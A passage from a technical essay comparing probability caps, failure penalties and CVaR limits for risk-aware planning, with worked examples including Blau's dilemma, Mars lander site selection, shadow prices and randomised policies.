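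However, a fixed penalty gives no reason to limit the size of a failure once failure is certain. Suppose a climate model applies a fixed penalty if warming ever exceeds 2°C. Once warming is certain to exceed 2°C, the penalty is the same for 2.1°C and 4°C, so the plan with the lowest expected cost is to stop cutting emissions. A penalty that grows with the size of the overshoot fixes this, but the user then has to choose a penalty for every size of overshoot.

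A penalty also sets the same exchange rate between risk and cost for every mission, which separate caps do not. Suppose two missions each have a 1% cap on the probability of failure. Lowering that probability from 1.1% to 1% costs 50 on mission A, and lowering it from 1% to 0.9% costs 1 on mission B. Running A at 1.1% and B at 0.9% would save 49 with the same expected number of failures, but A would exceed its cap. With a penalty of 10,000 for failure on either mission, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 10, so the planner would accept the extra risk on A and reduce the risk on B. Optimised risk allocation makes the same kind of transfer between the steps of one plan, but not between plans with separate caps.

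### Can free information make a planner worse off?

In the 1970s, decision theorists found what looked like a worse defect in caps. Under a chance constraint, free information can apparently leave a decision maker worse off, which should never happen because the decision maker can ignore the information.

In a version of the two-route example, the short route costs nothing and fails only if there is a storm, which has a probability of 4%. The long route costs 10 and never fails. The probability of failure is capped at 5%, so without a forecast the planner can take the short route at a cost of 0. Now the planner gets a perfect forecast for free, and the cap applies after the forecast arrives. If the forecast is clear, the planner still takes the short route. If it predicts a storm, the short route is certain to fail, so the planner must take the long one. The forecast therefore raises the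 expected cost from 0 to 4% of 10, or 0.4, so it is worth −0.4 to a planner that minimises expected cost.

The forecast also cuts the probability of failure from 4% to zero, and most people would happily accept a cost of 0.4 for that. But the capped planner treats 4% and 0% as equally good because both are below 5%, so it compares only the costs. With a penalty of 100 for failure, the expected total cost is 4 without the forecast and 0.4 with it, so the forecast is worth 3.6.

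An imperfect forecast falls in between. Suppose it predicts half of all storms and never gives a false alarm. After a clear forecast, the chance of a storm is about 2%, so the short route is still acceptable.

| Forecast | Expected cost under the 5% cap | Probability of failure | Expected total with a penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% | 4 |
| Predicts half of all storms | 0.2 | 2% | 2.2 |
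| Perfect | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |

The capped planner and the planner with a penalty take the same routes in every row and differ only on whether the forecasts are worth having. The capped planner values the imperfect forecast at −0.2 and the perfect one at −0.4, so the better forecast has the lower value. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, pointed out this pattern with his own example and called it an "apparent dilemma". He wrote it as 0 > EVSI > EVPI, where EVSI is the expected value of sample (imperfect) information and EVPI is the expected value of perfect information.

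A cap can also make information look too valuable. Suppose the probability of a storm is 6%. Without a forecast, the cap rules out the short route, so the cost is 10 and nothing fails. When the imperfect forecast is clear, the probability of a storm drops to about 3%, and the cap allows the short route. The expected cost falls from 10 to 0.3, so the forecast seems to be worth 9.7, but the probability of failure rises from zero to 3%. If a failure costs 1,000, the planner should take the long route whatever this forecast predicts, so the forecast is worth nothing.

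### The dispute

Charnes and Cooper, who helped invent chance constraints, replied to Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. They attributed the dilemma to what Blau called a basic chance-constrained model, and complained that he had hinted at broader philosophical objections without developing them.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson renewed the criticism in 1981. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance constraints with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner decides, sees what happens, and then pays to correct any shortfall. They distinguished mathematical equivalence between two models from economic equivalence, and argued that a model loses much of its practical usefulness when chance constraints replace recourse. The storm example illustrates how this can happen, since the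 cap and the penalty lead to identical routes but opposite conclusions about whether to buy a forecast. They also reviewed published applications and found little evidence that people used chance constraints with the necessary care.

In *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, Charnes and Cooper (1983) called the critics' case a "very simple artificial example" contrived to condemn all chance-constrained programming, and said that the analysis of it was wrong.

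Much of the disagreement seems to be about which model the name should refer to. LaValle explicitly compared the models in *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986), which worked out the best achievable values under different assumptions about what the planner knows. It matters a great deal whether the cap on failure probability applies again after each new piece of information or only once, at the start.

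If the cap applies only once, it covers the whole strategy, including what the vehicle will do after each possible forecast. The forecast then can't raise the lowest achievable cost. Taking the short route whatever the forecast still fails 4% of the time and still costs 0, so it remains acceptable. The same holds for any other problem, because every strategy that was available without the information is still available with it.

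This answers Blau's charge, but the answer has an uncomfortable consequence. Given a perfect forecast, the acceptable strategy with the lowest expected cost is to take the short route even when a storm is certain. A pilot who followed it would fly into a known storm on the grounds that a storm had been unlikely before the forecast. Most pilots would refuse, which raises the problem of time consistency.

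A cleverer version of the cap probably cannot avoid both problems in general. Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, argues that any violation of independence leads to situations in which a person prefers not to be informed. The argument assumes that the person foresees their later choices correctly and bases each choice only on what can still happen. A cap applied once avoids this result because it violates the second assumption. It permits flying into a storm on the grounds that the weather could have been clear.

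A compromise in which the charge for risk rises steeply as the probability of failure approaches the cap brings the problem back. Suppose the charge is 2,500 times the square of the probability, so that the charge for a 4% risk is 4, and suppose there is only one route. A perfect forecast can't change what the vehicle does, but it raises the expected charge from 4 to 100, which is 4% of 2,500. A charge proportional to the probability avoids this, because it is 4 on average with or without the forecast.

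Specialists argued about how strict this restriction is. Jagannathan had analysed information in chance-constrained problems with a more general utility function, and LaValle objected that the function had to be linear in one of its terms, which would invalidate Jagannathan's results. In *Response*, Jagannathan (1987) gave a counterexample and said the objection rested on an error. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, Nau reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

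So the critics are right about a cap that starts afresh after every observation. The controller at the end of the previous section resets its 15% bound each time it replans, so a better sensor could in principle raise its costs and appear not worth buying. The word "dilemma" overstates the practical harm if the user only wants to choose a route, because the routes in the table are sensible. The harm is serious if the user wants to use the model to decide how much to spend on forecasts, sensors or tests.

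### Is the penalty arbitrary?

Engineers who prefer to cap the probability of failure object that nobody knows what the penalty should be. NASA Tech Briefs (2013) describes a planner for Mars landings that Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata developed, and presents it as an alternative to the usual practice of "imposing an arbitrary penalty on failure states". It adds that a penalty can't explicitly bound the probability that a mission fails. Ono and colleagues make the same complaint about most planners in this tradition, which assign a large negative utility to failure without limiting its probability.

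The complaint about probabilities is correct, because the same penalty can lead to different probabilities of failure. With a penalty of 100, the planner in the storm example accepts a 4% risk because the long route costs 10. If the long route cost 3, the planner would accept no risk. If it cost 30, the planner would fly the short route with a 29% chance of a storm. The user learns the probability of failure only after the planner has finished.

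Long sequences make this worse. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of a failure that ends the sequence, and can remove the risk from any action at a cost of 0.2. Making every action safe costs 200. Taking every risk gives a 63% chance of failure, which at a penalty of 100 is an expected penalty of about 63, so a planner that minimises expected cost takes every risk. Each risk looks harmless on its own because it saves 0.2 and adds at most 0.1 to the expected penalty. Someone who chose a penalty of 100 because it seemed large next to 0.2 might not expect such a high chance of failure.

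A defender of penalties would say that this person chose the wrong number, and that a cap is a chosen number too. No natural fact makes 5% or 1% the right cap, and the researchers who tested p-Sulu chose its risk bounds themselves. A cap also hides the price of avoiding a failure. In the storm example, a cap of 5% costs nothing and a cap of 3% costs 10, which means paying 250 for each failure avoided. The user who asks for 3% doesn't see that price unless someone works it out. A penalty sets the price in advance but leaves the probability of failure to be worked out.

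Whether a penalty or a cap on the probability of failure is easier to choose depends on the failure. If a heating-oil company runs short and can buy oil from a competitor, the competitor's price is a good basis for the penalty, and a cap on the probability of a shortage would be more arbitrary. The scientific results lost when a rover crashes have no market price, and neither do the lives of passengers in a vehicle that carries them. In those cases, people may find it easier to agree on a 1% cap than on a penalty.

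Climate economists face this choice too. Some weigh the cost of cutting emissions against estimated damages, while others fix a temperature target and look for the cheapest way to meet it. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes work by Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz that combines the two approaches by replacing the target with a penalty on the risk of exceeding it and adding an explicit estimate of known damages. In their model, damages to agriculture, labour productivity and health accounted for 58% of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65% chance of success. More than half of the penalty could therefore be based on estimates of actual harm, though those estimates are uncertain, and the rest was still a judgement.

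They also found that the version with only a risk penalty and the version with a target gave nearly equivalent outcomes. This result comes from one model, but it suggests that a user who can't name a penalty may be able to derive one from a cap. In the storm example, a user who wants a risk of at most 3% needs a penalty just above 250, which makes the short route's expected penalty exceed 10. If the user keeps this penalty when a perfect forecast becomes available, the expected total falls from 10 to 0.4, so the forecast is worth 9.6. Ono and Kuwata's planner uses a similar conversion. It moves the constraint into the cost function as a penalty, then applies ordinary dynamic programming.

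## Third view: limit the average of the worst outcomes

A cap on the probability of failure and a fixed penalty both treat a centimetre of water over a dam the same as a flood that destroys a town. A penalty that grows with the size of the failure corrects this, but a planner that minimises the average loss may still accept a rare disaster, because a guaranteed loss of 0.5 and a 0.5% chance of losing 100 have the same average.

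Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a stated fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. It lies between the average over all cases and the loss in the single worst case, both of which are poor guides for an autonomous car. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average. Planning for the worst case would prevent the car from being driven at all, because any trip could end in a crash.

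### Value at risk and CVaR

The definition of CVaR builds on an older measure, *value at risk*. The 95% value at risk is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most 5% of cases. With L for the loss and α for the worst fraction, here 5%,

$$\mathrm{VaR}(L) = \min\{z : \Pr(L > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

A limit on value at risk is a chance constraint in different notation. If the 95% value at risk must be at most zero, the probability of a loss above zero must be at most 5%.

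CVaR is the average loss within that worst 5%. The mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev, who introduced the term, showed that it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}(L) = \min_c \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E[\max(L-c,\,0)] \Big\}.$$

Setting c to the value at risk gives the minimum. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst 5% of outcomes exceed that value.

Suppose a system loses 100 with probability 0.5% and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% value at risk is 0, because losses occur in fewer than 5% of cases. In 1,000 typical runs, the worst 50 consist of five that lose 100 and 45 that lose nothing, so the 95% CVaR, their average loss, is 10. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the value at risk would still be 0, but the CVaR would be 1,000.

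(Why include the 45 runs without a loss? Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR is not, in general, the average of the losses above the value at risk. That average would be 100 here, and it would still be 100 if the chance of a loss rose to 4%.)

For a sequence of decisions, L can be the total loss over all steps. In the first section's three cases of 1,000 actions, each action fails with probability one in 1,000. Suppose the system continues after a failure and each failure adds 1 to L.

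| How failures are related | Chance of any failure | Average total loss | 95% CVaR of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One faulty sensor causes them all | 0.1% | 1 | 20 |
| Independent | 63% | 1 | about 3.5 |
| Exactly one in every run | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The average is the same in all three cases. The faulty sensor case has the lowest chance of any failure but the highest CVaR, because the system fails 1,000 times when the sensor is faulty. If the first failure ends the mission, later failures don't matter and the chance of any failure is the right measure. If the system carries on and damage accumulates, CVaR is more informative.

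### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Applied to losses, they are:

- If one plan loses at least as much as another in every possible case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 10 raises the risk by 10.
- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
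- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks. This is called subadditivity.

CVaR has all four properties, but value at risk lacks subadditivity. Suppose two independent investments each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each has a 95% value at risk of 0, because 4% is below 5%. An investor who holds both has a 7.84% chance (1 − 0.96²) of losing something, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. The CVaR of each investment is 80, and the CVaR of the pair is 103.2, below the sum of 160.

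An investor who must keep value at risk low would therefore do better to put all the money into one of the investments. The chance of a loss is then still 4%, so the value at risk is 0, although the loss would be 200. CVaR would be 160 for the single investment, so a limit on CVaR favours spreading the money. In his talk *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which has the same title as the paper he co-wrote, Heath objects that value at risk can discourage diversification and that a firm cannot use it to allocate risk limits among its activities.

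Subadditivity lets us divide a limit on the CVaR of the total loss among the steps of a sequence, just as Boole's inequality lets us divide a limit on the total probability of failure. If the CVaR of the loss at each step stays within its share, and the shares sum to the limit, then the CVaR of the total loss stays within the limit. Value at risk gives no such guarantee, since two activities can each meet a value-at-risk limit of 0 while the value at risk of their combined loss is 100.

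This objection applies to adding values at risk that all use the same 5%. It doesn't apply to risk allocation as Ono and colleagues use it, because their method divides the probability itself, and probabilities of failure can be added safely. A joint bound of 5% might become 2.5% for each investment, and both investments would fail that test.

Not everyone accepts subadditivity as a general rule. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk and lead to higher payouts by deposit insurance schemes. Subadditivity compares the same two losses held separately and together, so it has little bearing on a merger that changes the losses, or on two climbing robots on one rope, where one can pull the other down.

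### From a CVaR limit to a chance constraint

A limit on CVaR can also serve as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. Let Z be the distance in metres by which a vehicle is past a wall, so that Z is −2 if the vehicle is two metres clear. Suppose the average of Z in the worst 5% of cases is at most zero. The value at risk is the boundary of that worst 5%, so it can't be higher than the average and must also be at most zero. The vehicle therefore passes the wall in at most 5% of cases.

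*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) derives this substitute as the best one of a certain type. A probability of failure is the average of a function that is 1 when Z is above zero and 0 otherwise. The jump at zero makes many chance-constrained problems non-convex. The paper replaces the 0-or-1 function with a convex function that never decreases, is never negative and equals 1 at zero. Any such function is at least as large as the 0-or-1 function everywhere, so if its average is at most α, the probability of failure is too.

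The lower the function, the less conservative the substitute. A convex function lies above its tangent, so a function that equals 1 at zero and has slope a there is at least 1 + aZ. It is also at least 0. The lowest candidate is therefore max(1 + aZ, 0), which is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Writing t for 1/a gives

$$\Pr(Z > 0) \;\le\; E\big[\max(1 + Z/t,\; 0)\big] \;\le\; \alpha.$$

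The planner may choose any positive t. Requiring the second inequality to hold for the best t is the same as requiring the CVaR of Z to be at most zero, so the CVaR limit is the tightest approximation of this type.

If t is one metre, a vehicle that just touches the wall counts as one failure, a vehicle one metre past it counts as two, and a vehicle that clears it by half a metre counts as half a failure. The method is conservative because it counts near misses, which a chance constraint ignores.

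For a single straight wall and a Gaussian error, a chance constraint of 10% requires a margin of 1.28 standard deviations. The CVaR limit requires 1.75, which leaves only about a 4% chance of crossing the wall. A course example in Stanford University's *Chance Constrained Optimization* shows a similar gap. The problem required a set of random conditions to hold together with probability 90%. The CVaR solution, computed from 1,000 samples, satisfied them in 96% of 10,000 new samples. Its objective value was 3.60 (higher is better). A solution that ignored the randomness reached 7.98 but met all the conditions only 3% of the time. The example doesn't give the best value achievable at exactly 90%, so we can't tell how much the extra caution reduced the objective value.

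Ovalle, Mazzadi and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Event Constrained Programming*. They call CVaR the least conservative convex approximation of an individual chance constraint, but say that it is often quite conservative in practice. Its advantage is computational, because a planner working from sampled scenarios can use it without adding a yes-or-no variable for each scenario. Enforcing the chance constraint directly requires those variables to record which scenarios the plan may fail in. S-shaped functions can follow the jump between success and failure more closely than CVaR, but they are not convex.

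To extend the method to joint constraints, the planner takes Z to be the largest breach of any condition at any step and limits the CVaR of Z. This avoids Boole's inequality and the need to choose shares, but Nemirovski and Shapiro note that taking the largest breach may destroy any simple structure the separate conditions had. They add that CVaR can be hard to compute exactly even for simple problems. Planners often estimate it from samples instead, but Geng and Xie warn that limiting the estimate may not guarantee that the chance constraint holds, and that nobody knows exactly how many samples would be enough.

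### The case for robots

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause. They define the robot's risk as the size of this deposit. They argue that any sensible rule for setting the deposit should have the four properties of coherence and two more. The first is that if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both should equal the sum of the separate deposits, because neither cost offsets the other. The second is that two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs should need the same deposit.

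They show what can go wrong with value at risk by comparing two plans. The first costs 1 or 2 with probability 40% each, and 3 with probability 20%. The second costs 1 or 1.99 with probability 40% each, and ten billion with probability 20%. With the worst fraction set at 30%, the value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot minimizing value at risk chooses the second plan, despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion. CVaR is about 2.67 for the first plan and 6.7 billion for the second.

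This warning is fair when a single cap covers losses that vary this much. But someone who favours caps could add a second, much stricter cap on the probability of enormous losses, as the passengers did for storms in the earlier flight plan. Majumdar and Pavone themselves consider chance constraints suitable for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions.

For such events, a CVaR limit adds very little to a limit on the probability of failure. If failure always costs 100 and nothing else costs anything, the 95% CVaR is 2,000 times the probability of failure, as long as that probability is at most 5%. Limiting CVaR to 10 is then the same as limiting the probability of failure to 0.5%.

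The six properties aren't a reason to prefer CVaR to a penalty either, because expected cost has all six. Majumdar and Pavone object that expected cost ignores the spread of outcomes, and that adjusting the costs to correct this can turn into "cost function hacking". Someone who favours penalties would answer that expected-utility theory recommends adjusting the costs.

CVaR also violates the independence condition of that theory. A certain loss of 10 has a 95% CVaR of 10, and a 0.4% chance of losing 100 has a CVaR of 8, so a planner that minimises CVaR takes the gamble. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the planner faces this choice or simply loses 100. The worst 5% of cases are then all losses of 100, so the CVaR is 100 either way and the planner is indifferent between the two options.

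### What the user has to supply

A limit on CVaR requires a scale of losses. Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money, so a user who avoided a penalty because nobody could decide its size will have the same difficulty measuring losses for CVaR. Sometimes a physical scale can replace money. The height of a flood and the number of degrees by which warming exceeds a target are good indicators of harm. The distance by which a vehicle's path enters a rock is a much weaker indicator, since one metre and two metres both destroy the vehicle.

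The user also needs reliable information about rare losses. In the case with a 0.5% chance of losing 100, a test of 100 runs has a 61% chance of containing no losses, in which case the estimated CVaR would be 0. A test of 1,000 runs contains five losses on average, but one loss more or fewer changes the estimate by 2, so estimates of 6 or 14 would be unsurprising. The estimated 95% value at risk would almost certainly be 0, which is correct. Sarykalin and colleagues accept that value-at-risk estimates are more stable, and that CVaR may do worse on new data if the model describes the tails badly. They suggest *mixed CVaR*, a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels, which depends less on the most extreme losses.

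A better reply to the worry about probabilities is that every coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, as Majumdar and Pavone explain. For 95% CVaR, the set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as probable as in the model. Raising the chance of losing 100 from 0.5% to 10% gives an expected loss of 10, which is the CVaR. So a CVaR limit of 10 keeps the expected loss within 10 even if the model understates the chance of disaster twentyfold. The limit gives no protection if the model omits a disaster or underestimates its size.

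The last difficulty is explaining the limit to the people who must approve it. A CVaR limit requires two numbers, the fraction of worst cases to average and the highest acceptable average, while a cap on the probability of failure requires only one. For sequences, Majumdar and Pavone recommend nesting these averages step by step to achieve time consistency, but concede that the result is harder to interpret.

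Regulators can adopt such a measure, as they have in banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks. According to Rau-Bredow, its 2016 rules on market risk replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. But banks measure their losses in money and employ specialists to calculate them. The passengers flying to Bedford would struggle to name an acceptable average loss in the worst 1% of flights.

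## Whether a cap is only a price chosen indirectly

The user gives Ono and Kuwata's planner for Mars landings a cap on the probability of failure. The planner then searches for the penalty at which an ordinary cost-minimising planner just stays within that cap. This penalty is the cap's *shadow price*, written λ. In many problems, though not all, every cap has a shadow price. In those problems, anyone who sets a cap also sets a penalty without seeing it, and the first two views differ only in which of the two numbers the user specifies.

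### Finding the penalty behind a cap

A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state, the chosen action and chance. In a *constrained* Markov decision process, the planner minimises one expected total, such as fuel use, while keeping another, such as wear on the wheels, below a limit. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* analyses such problems with a Lagrange multiplier, a price on each unit of the limited quantity.

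A joint chance constraint doesn't fit this form, but a limit on the expected number of failed steps does. Researchers in reservoir management already used such limits in the 1970s. *Joint chance-constrained dynamic programming* (2012) presented an early version of a method that builds on these limits, and Ono and colleagues described it in full two years later.

1. Replace the joint constraint with a limit of Δ on the expected number of failed steps. By Boole's inequality, a plan that meets this limit also meets the joint constraint.
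2. Choose a value for λ and add λ to the cost of every failed step.
3. Find the policy with the lowest expected total by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step.
4. Calculate the risk of that policy, meaning its expected number of failed steps. This takes a second backward pass. The risk from a state is 1 if the state counts as a failure and 0 if not, plus the average risk from the states that may come next.
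5. Raise λ if the risk is above Δ and lower it if the risk is below Δ. Then go back to step 3, and stop when further changes would make almost no difference.

Write I_k(x_k) for a number that is 1 if the system fails at step k and 0 otherwise. Step 3 then minimises

$$E\Big[g_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k(x_k,\mu_k(x_k)) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{N} I_k(x_k)\Big].$$

The planner first checks two special cases. If the minimum-cost policy, found with λ = 0, is already safe enough, λ needs no adjustment. If even the safest policy has a risk above Δ, the method can't find an acceptable plan.

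The search in step 5 works because a higher λ never leads to a riskier policy. Raising λ adds more to the total for a risky policy than for a safe one, so it can't make the risky one more attractive. The planner keeps a low λ whose policy is too risky and a high λ whose policy is acceptable, and tries values in between. When the search ends, it uses the policy for the high λ, so the result respects the cap. If each try halves the interval, ten tries shrink it about a thousandfold. Ono and colleagues use Brent's method, which is at least as fast.

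This method can handle the rover with two drives left and a 2% cap, from the discussion of penalties. With λ at 100, the planner again chooses the quick first drive, which leads to a total risk of 2.5%, above the cap. With λ at 200, it chooses the careful first drive, which has no risk. It also chooses the careful drive at 150 and 125, but returns to the quick one at 112.5. The search closes in on 120, where both drives have an expected total of 5. The upper end of the interval always gives the careful drive, so the planner chooses that one.

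The risk falls from 2.5% to zero at λ = 120 and never takes a value in between. The same thing happened in a much larger problem.

### A simulated landing on Mars

Ono and colleagues simulated a landing at East Margaritifer, a site on Mars, using terrain data from an orbiting camera. The map was two kilometres by two kilometres, divided into one-metre cells, so the lander's projected landing point could be in any of four million cells at each step. Landing on a steep slope or an obstacle like a rock counted as failure. After landing, the rover had to visit a specified number of nine science targets, labelled A to I, by the shortest route, and the aim was to minimise the length of that route.

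The lander could move its projected landing point in three stages, by up to 3,000 metres during entry into the atmosphere, 20 metres during powered descent, and 6 metres during a final stage that avoids hazards. A random error followed each stage, with three standard deviations equal to 500 metres after the first, 10 metres after the second and 2 metres after the third. The first aim therefore matters most, because if the entry error carries the lander over bad terrain, the later stages can move it at most 26 metres.

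| Risk bound | λ | Computed risk | Published expected drive | First aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 725.2 | 0.990% | 637.81 m | Near target D |
| 0.1% | 801.0 | 0.0160% | 644.82 m | Near target E |
| 0.01% | 910.5 | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | Near target E |

The drive from the area around E is slightly longer, but there are fewer obstacles nearby. In 40 further runs with randomly placed targets, the method needed 16 values of λ and about three minutes of computing on average. Engineers can compute the policy on the ground and store it on the lander as a table.

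These results support caps in one important respect, because it would be very hard to guarantee a particular level of safety by guessing a penalty. The risk bounds in the table differ by a factor of 100, but the corresponding penalties differ by only about a quarter. An engineer who wanted a risk near 0.01% and set the penalty a fifth too low would get a risk close to 1%. At a λ of about 800, the best aim jumps from D to E and the risk drops abruptly from above 0.1% to about 0.016%, so no value of λ produces a risk of 0.1%.

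Someone who favours penalties would look at the second column and ask why the 1% cap equates a lost lander with only 725 metres of driving. The published figures imply that seven more metres of expected driving would have removed about 98% of the risk. A mission manager asked directly how far a rover should drive to save a lander would probably give a much larger number. With any penalty above about 800, the planner would have chosen E. As in the storm example, readers can't see this trade from the cap unless λ is reported too.

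(The published distances can't be exactly right. With λ at 725.2, they give a total of 644.99 for the plan near D and 644.94 for the 0.1% plan near E, so the planner should have chosen E. The figures make sense if they are the lower bounds that the algorithm computes along the way. Adding the stated error bounds then gives expected drives of 637.88, 645.49 and 645.55 metres, and the extra distance is nearly eight metres instead of seven.)

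The safer site may add even less than eight metres of driving. A cost map in the same study suggests that a failed landing incurs λ and no driving distance. If so, the plan near D looks shorter partly because it crashes more often and each crash counts as a drive of zero metres. Among successful landings, the average drive would be about 644 metres for D and 645 or 646 for E, so the safer site adds only about a metre. A failed landing would also be only about 80 metres worse than an average successful one, because the penalty of 725 replaces a drive of about 644. A shadow price is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which other costs a failure cancels.

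A planner can also find how much a limit worsens the result by solving the problem with two different limits. Ono and colleagues did this for a simulated Moon landing with a 10% risk bound and a limit on journey time. Slower routes that use the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun can bring a lander down at a steeper angle, which makes its landing area smaller. The expected drive on the surface was 676.5 metres with ten days allowed and 648.5 metres with 100 days, so the shorter limit adds 28 metres.

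### Plans that no penalty can select

Suppose a lander can aim at three sites and the user sets a 1% cap. North needs the shortest drive but has a 2% risk. Middle needs 8 metres more driving than North and has a 1% risk. South needs 10 metres more than North and has no risk. A planner that compares the sites directly will choose Middle, which has the shortest drive of the sites within the cap. The next table gives the expected total for each site at three different penalties.

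| Penalty for failure | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| 500 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 600 | 12 | 14 | 10 |

North has the lowest total when the penalty is below 500, and South has the lowest when it is above 500. Middle never has the lowest total, because it beats South only if the penalty is below 200 and beats North only if the penalty is above 800. So a cap can select a plan that no fixed penalty would select, and in this sense the two are not equivalent.

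Chance-constrained dynamic programming tests plans only through λ, so it also misses Middle. It returns South, which requires a drive two metres longer than necessary. To judge how much such misses matter, the planner can calculate a lower limit on the driving distance of every acceptable plan. A plan within the cap adds at most λΔ in expected penalties, so its distance can't be less than the lowest total minus λΔ. In this example, λ = 500 gives the best lower limit, 10 − 5 = 5 metres. The best acceptable site requires a drive of 8 metres, and the difference of 3 metres is called the *duality gap*.

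If a problem is convex, like planning a path without obstacles in the first view, there is generally no such gap. Obstacles and separate landing sites can create one because they force the planner to jump between quite different plans. In the Mars study, however, the loss was very small. With the 0.1% bound, where the jump between D and E caused the gap, the calculation proves that no acceptable plan could shorten the expected drive by more than 67 centimetres. Ono and colleagues also tested the method on a single-stage version of the problem with 100 random sets of targets, finding the true best aim for each set by trying all four million cells. The method found that aim in 24 cases, and its error stayed within the calculated limit in all 100.

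A different kind of penalty can make Middle the best plan. Instead of penalizing each failure, the user could add 10 metres for each percentage point of the plan's risk above 1%. The totals are then 10 metres for North, 8 for Middle and 10 for South. *CSPO* (2026), which concerns learning under constraints, explains that some penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match a constraint exactly at a finite rate, under additional conditions. A smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically needs a rate that grows without bound.

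But a charge on excess risk is still a form of cap. It applies only to risk above one percent, and it depends on the whole plan's probability of failure, not on what happens to the lander. It therefore isn't the price on outcomes that follows from expected-utility theory, and ordinary dynamic programming can't handle it any better than the original cap.

### Whether to toss a coin between landing sites

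The lander can reduce the average extra drive from Middle's 8 metres to 5, the lower limit, by choosing between North and South at random. If it flips a fair coin to choose, the total probability of failure is half of 2%, or 1%, which meets the cap.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, show that randomising closes the gap for joint chance constraints in general, under mild technical conditions. The planner needs at most two ordinary policies and picks between them at random before the start. Their method also searches for the right λ, but it adds a yes-or-no entry to the state that records whether the system has stayed safe so far, and it gives a reward of λ to a run that is still safe at the end. It therefore doesn't rely on Boole's inequality. A run that fails at three steps loses the reward once, whereas the earlier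 method would add three penalties.

Extra constraints require only a little more randomness. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a planner facing K limits on long-run average costs never needs to randomise in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a similar result for problems where later costs count for less.

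At least in theory, the best policy without randomness can have an arbitrarily worse expected payoff than the best one with it, as Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues (2018) note in *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*. If we remove Middle from the example and South needs 10,000 more metres of driving than North, a planner that can't randomise must accept all 10,000, while a coin toss cuts the average to 5,000. We could make the distance as long as we like, so the loss has no upper limit.

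Whether anyone should do this depends on how many landers there are. An agency with 100 landers could send 50 to each site without tossing a coin and expect one failure, so the 1% would accurately describe the fleet.

For a single lander, a coin toss is much harder to defend. If the coin comes up heads, the engineers have to send the lander to a site with twice the permitted risk, although they have learned nothing new about Mars and know of a safe site only ten metres worse. Anyone who can set a penalty for losing the lander also has no reason to toss a coin. With a penalty of 300, the totals are 6 for North, 8 for the coin and 10 for South. With a penalty of 700, they are 14, 12 and 10. The coin's total always lies between those of the two sites, so one of the sites is always at least as good. The coin looks attractive only to a planner that gives no weight to risk below the cap and therefore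 takes as much risk as the cap allows.

In the Mars study, the planner could have raised the risk to the permitted 0.1% by aiming at D with a probability of about 9% and at E otherwise. This would have shortened the expected drive by at most 67 centimetres and multiplied the risk by six, and it is hard to imagine a mission manager approving that.

Some researchers accept randomness anyway. *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* proposes a policy that repeatedly tosses a biased coin to choose between two actions, where both the bias and the actions depend on the state. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, instead gives an efficient algorithm for finding deterministic policies that are nearly as good as the best deterministic policy.

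A user who rejects coins can choose either Middle or South, which is two metres longer. Most people would probably choose South, since two metres is very little extra driving to remove a 1% chance of losing the lander. But choosing South for that reason means valuing the lander at more than 200 metres of driving, so even a user who started with a cap ends up using a price.

Under a cap, an optimal policy may deliberately choose an action that is likely to fail when every safe action scores badly on the objective. Schmid and colleagues also expect many users to find this result "controversial". It follows from the shadow price, λ. If λ is 725 metres and the only safe course from some position is 800 metres longer than a course that is certain to fail, the planner chooses the course that fails. The plan can still meet a 1% cap if the system seldom reaches that position. A failure penalty of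 725 metres has exactly the same effect.

### Fixed penalties and limits in reinforcement learning

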